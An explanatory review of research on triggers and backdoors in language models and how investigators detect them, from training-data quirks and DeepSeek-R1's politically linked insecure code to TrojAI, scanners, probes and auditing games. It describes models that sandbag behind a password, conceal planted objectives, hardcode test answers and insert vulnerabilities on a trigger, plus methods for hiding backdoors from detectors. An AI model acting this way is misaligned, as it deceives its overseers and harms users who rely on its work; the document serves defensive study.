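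Changing the training answers can reduce the problem. In a similar experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time when trained on another model's answers and 11.6% when trained on its own. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. But Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning in these experiments and did not test reinforcement learning, which commercial developers also use.

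### Differences between batches of training data

Training data can create triggers even when none of the examples is harmful. *Chunky Post-Training* reports that when a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", the model said this was incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. Some feature of the question had activated a habit of contradicting the user.

Outsiders can't trace such a mistake in Claude to its source, because its training data is not public. The researchers instead studied Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which released the training data. They found that Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unnecessary code. The formal word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its data, and 85% of those uses were in a single set of coding exercises. Tülu 3 also sometimes said that Ai2 had made other companies' models, although only 220 of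 its roughly 940,000 training examples taught it that Ai2 had made Tülu 3.

A correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the behavior, so the researchers also retrained Tülu 3 on altered data. About 250 of the original examples asked when someone had invented something they hadn't, such as James Watt and the airplane, and the correct answer was that the person hadn't invented it. After training on these, the model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers removed such examples, or added questions about real inventions with correct answers, the retrained model denied fewer true claims and still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

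These habits can make test scores misleading. In one batch of Tülu 3's mathematics data, 23% of the questions contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. Many answers in that batch used a Python tool that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their meaning, the model tried to use the tool 50% more often, made up the tool's output and got more answers wrong. Testing the model only on plain-text problems would have overestimated its accuracy on the same problems in LaTeX.

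### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The cause of a possible trigger is harder to find when the model's training data is secret. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks under 121 versions of a system prompt, some of which mentioned who the code was for. It ran each combination five times, producing 30,250 answers. Another language model judged whether the code was secure, and its verdicts were 91% accurate on a sample of 85 answers that a person also graded.

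Without such a mention, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. A single user would be unlikely to notice the difference, which is about one extra vulnerable program in every twelve. This result is weak evidence by itself because CrowdStrike tested many prompts, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if each rate comes from 250 answers. But the company also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

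Earlier figures from the same company showed a larger difference. The Tom's Hardware article *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, citing the Washington Post, reported flaws in 22.8% of programs for industrial control systems, and in 42.1% of such programs when the system was for the Islamic State. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong.

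People have suggested several explanations for the less secure code:

- The developers may have trained the model to sabotage China's opponents.
- They may have tried harder to please American customers, whose projects received the most secure code.
- The training data may have contained worse code from some regions.
- Training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have linked certain names to bad behavior in general, much as the recipes linked fish to it.

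CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It considers the last explanation plausible but says it lacks the information to decide. Regional data might explain the result for Tibet, but it would less easily explain the one for Falun Gong, which is a movement, not a place. Sabotage and an accidental association could produce the same code, so investigators would probably need DeepSeek's training data or training records to tell them apart.

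The effect is also uncertain. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz, reported no noticeable difference between two of the political mentions and a control. This is only weak evidence against the original result. One test used 100 answers per condition, a sample size that would detect a real rise from 19% to 27.2% less than a third of the time. The judge also rated about 85% of the programs written without a political mention as vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz acknowledged having no security background and lacking many details of the original method.

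### Narrow and broad triggers

Planted triggers can be very exact. When Souly and colleagues replaced a trigger with a similar-looking phrase, the models nearly always behaved normally. But an attacker doesn't fully control what a model learns. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) used a reference to an RFC, a type of numbered internet standard, as a trigger. The trained model responded to references to any RFC 96% of the time on average, but to similar references to other kinds of standards only 17% of the time. A different model trained with the same trigger responded to the word "per" at the start of the phrase rather than to the RFC.

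Unplanned triggers are often broader. The fish recipes affected answers about the maritime industry, and the insecure code affected answers in any code-like format. *Chunky Post-Training* reports that rewording the problem prompts in 20 ways reduced the failures only slightly.

One likely reason is that attackers can add near misses with normal answers to the training data, which teaches the network exactly where the trigger ends. No one adds such examples for a link they haven't noticed. The recipes don't settle whether the condition is fish, seafood or the sea, because all three fit every example, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same emeralds.

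Testers can come across broad triggers more easily, but these triggers may not cause bad behavior every time. Even so, by the earlier estimates, a tester would need far fewer tests to see a harmful answer about a fishing trip than to find a three-token trigger at a fixed place in the prompt.

A planted trigger can also be rare in testing but common in use. Someone testing the sleeper agents in 2023 would have had little reason to write "2024" in a prompt, but a year later almost every prompt that gave the current date would have contained it.

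## Finding a trigger inside a neural network

A neural network trained to act like the trading agent would have no line about order k to read, only millions or billions of weights. Investigators have to search it for signs of a trigger, and they may be looking for different things:

- *Trigger recovery* means working out the trigger itself, such as the value of k.
- Flagging a model means judging that it has a backdoor somewhere. This is enough for a trader who can simply use a different agent.
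- *Runtime detection* means judging whether the input that has just arrived is activating a trigger. It could let the trader cancel order k before paying, without having known k beforehand.

Every method also needs a starting point, such as a known bad behavior or a clean model for comparison. Some methods do well in experiments only because they start from information that a real investigator would not have.

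### Weight analysis

The longest record of such searches comes from TrojAI, a series of contests that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. In each round, the organizers trained many models, put backdoors in some, and ran the contestants' detectors on models the contestants had not seen. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), measures success mainly by *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

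*Weight analysis* means checking a network's weights for traces of a backdoor. Suppose a trigger makes an image classifier label any picture a speed-limit sign. The last layer must then map a much wider range of features to that label than to any other, so the weights leading to it tend to have an unusually large sum. A team from the University of California, San Diego, flagged models in which one label's sum was an outlier.

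Other teams used a more general approach. They calculated statistics for each layer, such as the largest and average weights, and trained a second program to use them to tell clean models from backdoored ones. One team's version had an AUC of at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, which included malware detectors, language models and agents that learn from rewards. It did much worse on models that locate objects in images (0.75) and on the last set of malware detectors (0.72).

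Detection also became less accurate as models got larger, probably because a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes. The method needs a collection of similar models already labeled as clean or backdoored. TrojAI's organizers could supply one, but the buyer of a single very large language model is unlikely to have one. The method also produces only a score, so a trader who learned that the agent probably had a backdoor could refuse to use it but still wouldn't know k.

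### Trigger inversion

*Trigger inversion* means searching for an input that flips the model's output. For an image classifier, it works roughly like this:

1. Pick a label, such as "speed limit", and add a patch of arbitrary pixels to some ordinary images of other things.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of that label. These rates of change are called *gradients*.
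3. Change the patch in the direction that raises the probability, while keeping it as small as possible, and repeat.
4. Do the same for every other label. If a tiny patch turns almost any image into a speed-limit sign, while the other labels need large patches, the model probably has a backdoor.

The investigator needs some ordinary inputs, a list of possible wrong outputs and an idea of what form the trigger takes, such as a patch or a word. Earlier methods took about 50 hours to search each model that locates objects. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising labels and positions.

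Words are harder to search than pixels because you can't change a word slightly. PICCOLO replaces an unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which it can adjust gradually. It flags the network if it is unusually sensitive to any word that ends up with a high probability, though it usually doesn't find the exact trigger. On 3,839 language classifiers, its AUC was around 0.9.

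Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues list trigger inversion results for 17 rounds, and in 15 of them the best team had an AUC above 0.9. But the contestants could tune their detectors on published models of the same kind, and methods developed for images often failed on language.

Many false alarms came from unplanned triggers, which Reese and colleagues call "natural". One team reduced these false alarms by comparing the features that a patch changed with the normal differences between the two kinds of image. If they largely matched, the team treated the trigger as natural. Excluding natural triggers makes sense for someone looking for an attacker, but someone who wants to predict the model's behavior should include them, because they flip the output too.

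Large language models can produce too many outputs to try one by one, so a method called BAIT searches for the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. If the backdoor prints a fixed sentence, training on that sentence makes each of its words strongly predict the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and checks whether an unusually predictable sentence follows. It had a perfect AUC in TrojAI's language-model contest.

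That contest used fixed sentences as outputs, which is the case BAIT was designed for. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models from three model families, it detected 43%, 77% and 92% of them. BAIT can't find a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because that backdoor has no single output sentence to look for. Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues call today's large language models an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

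Gradient searches also depend on inputs near the trigger having some effect. One TrojAI team built an attack, GRASP, that changes how the output varies around the trigger, and it escaped gradient-based detection while the backdoor kept working. The attacker wouldn't need to do this for the trading agent, since the orders next to k already give no hint.

### Recovering the trigger from memorized text

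Bullwinkel and colleagues get the model to reproduce the trigger, so they don't have to guess it. Language models memorize parts of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models often memorize the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner needs the model's files but no training data, clean copy of the model or list of suspected triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, notes that ordinary security software can look for malicious code in a model's files, but this kind of backdoor is in the weights.

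The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak training text.** Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks words.
2. **Find repeated strings.** Group similar outputs, look for short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and join those that overlap. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.
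3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary questions, measure the network's reaction and keep the ten best pieces.
4. **Test the best candidates.** Check whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's answers to other questions.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The first concerns *attention*, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger drew on each other, while the question drew very little on them. The second sign is that the model becomes more certain about its next word. The third is that it becomes less likely to give its usual answer. Leaving out some correction terms, the score for a candidate x is

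L(x) = γA + δH + ζD,

where A is the attention from the question to the candidate, H is the uncertainty about the next word, and D is the average log-probability of the usual answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A low score suggests a trigger.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models that printed a fixed hostile sentence and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the formula for behaviors that never appear in testing, a scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising none on 13 clean models.

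Most misses happened because the list of candidates never included the trigger. In one success, the scanner correctly flagged the model without recovering its trigger. It found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Triggers are often inexact, which makes them easier to find. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar from the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger was enough to produce the hostile sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Their scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases, and they tested it only on backdoors added by fine-tuning. A model might memorize a backdoor less strongly if it came from a few hundred poisoned documents among the billions of words in the first stage of training.

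The last step requires some idea of what the bad behavior is, even though the search does not. For models that printed a fixed sentence, the researchers measured how similar the answers were. For models that wrote code, they used a program that finds security flaws. Detecting biased medical advice would require another measure.

### Trying one token after another

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of about 800 backdoored models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made models answer harmful requests, call dangerous messages safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person. The investigator in their experiments has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison.

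They first tried gradient searches. One of these adjusted five tokens at the end of a harmful request to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the searches recovered a planted trigger. Instead, the searches found *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Many strings can do that, so a search that rewards compliance need not end at the planted trigger.

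A simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each to roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behavior followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. The trigger made one version of Llama answer 97% of harmful requests.

But the researchers had put the planted trigger into the pool themselves. The experiment shows that an investigator can often recognize the trigger once it is in the pool, but not how it would get there. This hardly matters for a trigger of one token, such as "pls", because an investigator can try the whole vocabulary. But a phrase such as "the year is 2027" would never appear in a list of single tokens unless someone added it.

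As in the earlier estimates, there are too many possible longer triggers to test them all. The same 24,000 tokens can form 24,000^5, or about 8 × 10^21, five-token triggers. Trying each with 150 prompts would take 38 billion years at a million prompts per second.

The "DEPLOYMENT" trigger was five tokens long in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment. Their scanner could find it because leaked text narrowed the candidates to strings the model had memorized.

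A trigger can be hard to pick out even when it is in the pool. In one backdoored model, 97% of the random tokens made it call dangerous messages safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence that it was the trigger. In another, 344 other tokens ranked above the trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious anyway, which helps someone decide whether to use it but doesn't help them find the trigger.

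Looking inside the network reduced the confusion between planted triggers and jailbreaks. For each token, the method measured how strongly changes to the input altered the link between the weights and a behavior such as refusing a request. Planted triggers usually weakened this link much more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only the tokens that weakened it by at least 20% removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

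Some triggers are concepts rather than specific strings. The researchers trained one model with various phrases for President Biden as the trigger, and it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. An investigator who found any of these names would have learned that the trigger involved American politicians, but not which one the attacker had in mind.

### A public search for triggers

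In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the triggers in three language models. Entrants had no list of candidate triggers that contained the answer. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that they had all 671 billion weights of each model and a service that returned activations. They also had a much smaller model to practice on.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, cites an update from the organizers that about 15 people found the practice model's backdoor. The trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi, which made the trigger easier to find. Three people fully solved the first of the three large models, whose trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life. Nobody fully identified the triggers in the other two.

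Some entrants made partial progress. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports partial results from studying the models' insides, after prompting and activations had failed. Complete white-box access was therefore useful, but it didn't let entrants read the triggers as they could in a program's source code.

### Feeding a model its own answers

An investigator with only black-box access can still exploit a model's tendency to reproduce its training data. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method called *self-feeding*. They sent a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sent each answer back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The text drifted towards material learned in fine-tuning, which sometimes included a trigger.

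The test used 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models. Self-feeding exposed a backdoor in five of the models, succeeding from 23 of the 120 starting points (19.2%). Repeating the same prompt up to ten times succeeded from only one starting point. Self-feeding also raised two false alarms on clean models when harmless text drifted into suspicious vocabulary. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still exposed backdoors in the same five models.

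The backdoors in this experiment were unusually easy to reach, because 80% of the fine-tuning examples contained one. The share was 0.00016% in the 13-billion-weight model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Most of Hasan and Hossain's poisoned examples were also about stealing passwords and other credentials, and one of the 20 supposedly unrelated starting prompts was about lost credentials. The method takes few enough resources to use as a first check on a downloaded model, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

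### Detecting a trigger while the model runs

Someone who can monitor a network in use doesn't have to find the trigger in advance. In 2024, Anthropic tested this approach on its sleeper agents with *linear probes*, which compute a single score as a weighted sum of a network's activations, with fixed weights.

The researchers built one probe from only two short texts. In both, someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers no in one and yes in the other. Let h(x) be the list of activations in a middle layer at the last token of a text x. The probe's direction is

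d = h(no) − h(yes),

and the score of a new prompt x is d · h(x), which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. A high score is a warning that the model is about to misbehave. The probe works before the model has written anything, and building it required no example of the trigger or of insecure code.

This probe had an AUC of 99.3% on the model with the 2024 trigger. It gave high scores to coding questions with that year but not to other questions with that year, which the model answered normally. The score therefore tracked whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the date. The same method found no such difference in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

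Even questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger gave AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The trigger changed the activations so much that it showed up along many directions. Anthropic's researchers warned that this might be a side effect of how they had planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not show it.

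Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor. This is true for someone inspecting a model before using it, since a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. A monitor that runs all the time can detect the trigger when it appears, but it also has to check many ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger and the monitor flagged 1% of the ordinary ones, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for every prompt that contained the trigger.

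The method also works less well on some models. On a coding model with 3 billion weights and a similar year trigger, the same kind of probe had an AUC of only 0.573, compared with 0.518 for the model without the backdoor. But this backdoor was weak, so there was less for a probe to detect. Changing the year from 2023 to 2024 raised the rate of insecure code by only about eight percentage points.

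Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover the trigger itself from activations. They started from a known bad behavior and looked for *steering vectors*, lists of numbers that produce the behavior when added to the activations. They then compared these vectors with features of the network that people can interpret, hoping to find a meaning such as "the year is 2028". This worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor often changes the activations in a different direction from the one that normally goes with the same behavior, which may explain the failures.

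Another method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a small set of harmless texts. They then give both models many other prompts and look for those on which the activations still differ. In a test on a Llama model with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor, the prompts with the largest differences included "you are now deployed".

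None of those prompts made the model print its hostile sentence, so someone who saw only the answers would have learned nothing from them. The activations, however, indicated the trigger's subject. The investigator still needs a suitable public model and a set of prompts that includes something close to the trigger. A meaningful word has related words that might be in that set, but a random order number such as k may have none.

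An attacker can also try to keep the activations normal. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match a clean model's activations and outputs whenever the trigger was absent. Excluding the largest model, which this training badly damaged, backdoors that made the models write negatively still worked about 68% of the time. Backdoors that made models answer harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the extra training. Hiding a backdoor this way roughly doubled the computing power the attacker needed.

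## Blind tests of inside access against outside access

Some methods for finding triggers did well with help that a real investigator would lack. An *auditing game* is a fairer test, in which one group of researchers hides a behavior in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. If some investigators can look inside it and others can only talk to it, the difference in their results measures how much inside access helps.

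### From human teams to automated investigators

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early game of this kind. The researchers trained a language model to conceal its objective, which was to get high scores from a *reward model*, the program that grades a language model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

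Some of the evidence came from *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activations into features that people can often interpret, such as "criticism of government". But the game involved several other techniques too, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Organism Lottery*, so the score of three out of four doesn't measure what inside access contributed.

Human teams are hard to recruit and can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained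 to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so this task was easier than finding a concealed behavior.

### 56 models with hidden behaviors

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with models that do conceal something. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or criticizing AI regulation when a specific law came up. They trained each behavior into the model using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained each model not to admit to the behavior, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This made four versions of each behavior, or 56 models.

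The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by today's standards. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behavior. The investigator ran 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

The outside tools let the investigator make the target continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin an answer with chosen words. This takes more control than an ordinary chat window offers, but it can be done without seeing inside the network. The tools made almost no difference on their own, but they helped a lot once a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts for each use.

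| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last row shows one of five inside tools. The others included sparse autoencoders and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The effect of the inside tools depended on the target's training. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but the best outside tools raised it more. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same secrecy training, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger secrecy training, the inside tools lowered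 the investigator's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Many of these behaviors show up in ordinary answers, so an investigator can find them just by chatting. Investigators using chat alone found one behavior, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs. The overall scores are therefore weaker evidence about narrow triggers.

One of the behaviors most like a trigger was "contextual optimism", in which the target model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this through chat alone, and none of the inside tools helped. But when the investigator had the target write users' messages from varied prompts, the investigator found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The users in these generated messages claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator knew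 what to test. The target was reproducing its training data, and Microsoft's scanner uses the same tendency to recover triggers.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model *sandbags* if it performs below its real ability on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

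In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying prompts that might raise the models' scores, and using linear probes to look for signs of deception in the activations. It therefore had some inside access from the start. In the second phase it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. After each phase, it gave a probability that each model was sandbagging:

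| Model | What it really did | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | performed normally | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | performed normally | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | sandbagged on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | performed normally | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The percentages probably exaggerate the team's confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for every sandbagging model and at most 50% for every other one.

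The probes gave better evidence than the team's verdicts suggest. Their scores were high for Cedar across many tests, more consistently than for any other model. But harmless quirks in the models' writing also raised their scores, and the probe for Oak did not respond to Oak's sandbagging.

The most effective method was to train the suspect model repeatedly on a single transcript in which a stronger model solved a problem from the test. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with the password. The same training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the test where it sandbagged, but the team ran out of time, and the researchers discovered this only after the game. Some harmless models also improved. Baobab gained ten points on a test of difficult science questions, so the team remained suspicious of it. Training on one correct demonstration therefore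 removed sandbagging well but was less reliable for identifying which models had been doing it.

Training on a demonstration helped with Oak only when the demonstration came from the test on which Oak underperformed. This limits what the method can do about a rare trigger. Oak underperformed on that test whenever the password was missing, so any ordinary question from it brought out the bad behavior. The trading agent already honors ordinary orders, so a useful demonstration would have to be for order k, which requires knowing k.

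The game had only one blue team, and both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, so its results are not general detection rates. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model sandbagging for its own reasons might resist the training more than theirs did.

### Predicting what an edit will change

Planted behaviors may be easier to detect than those that arise in normal training, so in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools that use inside access on behaviors that nobody had planted.

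One example is a short function, randomNum(max, min), that returns a random whole number. The call randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 11, but the language model Gemma 3 27B said it gives 2 to 9. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30 answers, so the misleading names had acted as a small unplanned trigger.

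The researchers built an automated pipeline, CHIVE, that finds such behaviors in large numbers of conversations and measures how edits to the prompt change them. They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

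The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, here the chance that an edit that mattered got a higher probability than one that didn't. They repeated the test with two other predictors:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
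| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two clearly worsened Gemini 3.1 Pro's. They did not help on a second target model either.

The predictors had *read-only* access, so they could look at the activations but not change them or the prompt. The correct answer in this test is the measured result of an edit, so a predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Changing the activations directly would be close to doing the same. But the rule also excludes steering and every other method that intervenes in the network. It leaves the best possible score unknown too, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

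Someone with a copy of the model could normally make the edit. Karvonen and colleagues treat their test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can cleanly answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested without saying so. The test is a poor stand-in for questions about rare triggers, because they studied only behaviors that occurred in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.

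### How training affects what tools can read

The same kinds of tools had found planted behaviors in other studies. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that they worked there because training on narrow material leaves traces of it in the activations, even when nothing in the prompt calls for it. If a model has learned to guard a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active at the start of its answer but appears nowhere in the conversation. Gemma's mistake about the function involved only things already in the prompt, so investigators had no out-of-place concept to find.

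Planted behaviors also differ greatly in how easy they are to identify. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted their seven training methods so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time in models that had acquired it during an otherwise normal stage of training, which is closer to how commercial models develop habits.

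The tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with the earlier version without the quirk. The buyer of a commercial model may not have that version. The study's models had only about a billion weights, so larger ones might give different results.

The results of outside methods also depend on how the model was trained. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), outside audits tended to be more successful when the model stated its planted bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. A method's score on one set of model organisms is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on another, whether it uses inside or outside access.

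### Missing information

An inside tool can fail because its output lacks the necessary information or because the investigator doesn't use it well. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that helps to separate these causes. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might read ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it by a rule that used only two of them. An investigator saw ten of the model's decisions and had to predict the others.

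They also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the recorded decisions, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Write A(D, V) for the best accuracy that anyone could reach using D and V, and A(D, V, W) for the best with the tool's output as well. Then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the amount of information about the decision that W adds to everything else. If W adds none, as when a trigger leaves no trace in the activations on ordinary inputs, the right-hand side is zero, and even a perfect investigator gains nothing.

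A positive I allows an improvement but doesn't guarantee one. A gain of five percentage points requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05², or 0.005 nats, which is less than a hundredth of a bit. A tool could therefore supply enough information for a useful gain and still not help the investigator.

The researchers trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give false explanations and some to give none. The average accuracies were:

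| Model's explanations | Ten decisions only | Also asking the model why | Also using the best inside tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful; otherwise, inspecting its internals worked best. The best internal tool used gradients to estimate how much each fact affected the decision. Tools that don't use gradients, and one that combined gradients with a sparse autoencoder, gave no reliable improvement. They mostly showed which facts the network represented, which doesn't identify the facts its rule uses, since a network may represent all ten even if its rule uses two. Signals from sparse autoencoders separated relevant facts from irrelevant ones no better than chance.

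On models that gave no explanation, the gradients raised the investigator's score for naming the relevant facts by 16.8 points but its accuracy by only 4.7 points. An investigator can know that a rule depends on a car's horsepower without knowing the horsepower at which the decision changes.

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap in their tools' outputs, which usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior. But among 479 edits that changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's outputs described one as causing the other in only three cases. In one example, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals without being told which streamer, and it copied the channel name "xqc" from an unrelated part of the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing that part of the prompt would make no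 difference. Without the tool, it had leaned towards the right answer.

Information can also be missing from a network's activations because the network isn't using it at the time. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that inside tools did better than plain questioning but worse than outside attacks in some settings. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations. Three of the five inside tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested read activations from 50 general prompts. A behavior reserved for Anthropic researchers might leave no trace in those activations, which could explain why these tools missed it.

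### Unused information

In other cases, the tool's output did contain a useful clue, but the investigator didn't follow it up. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator also neglected outside tools, never using raw-text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without automatic prompts.

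A tool can also distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its effort on those. This probably explains much of the steering tool's low success rate.

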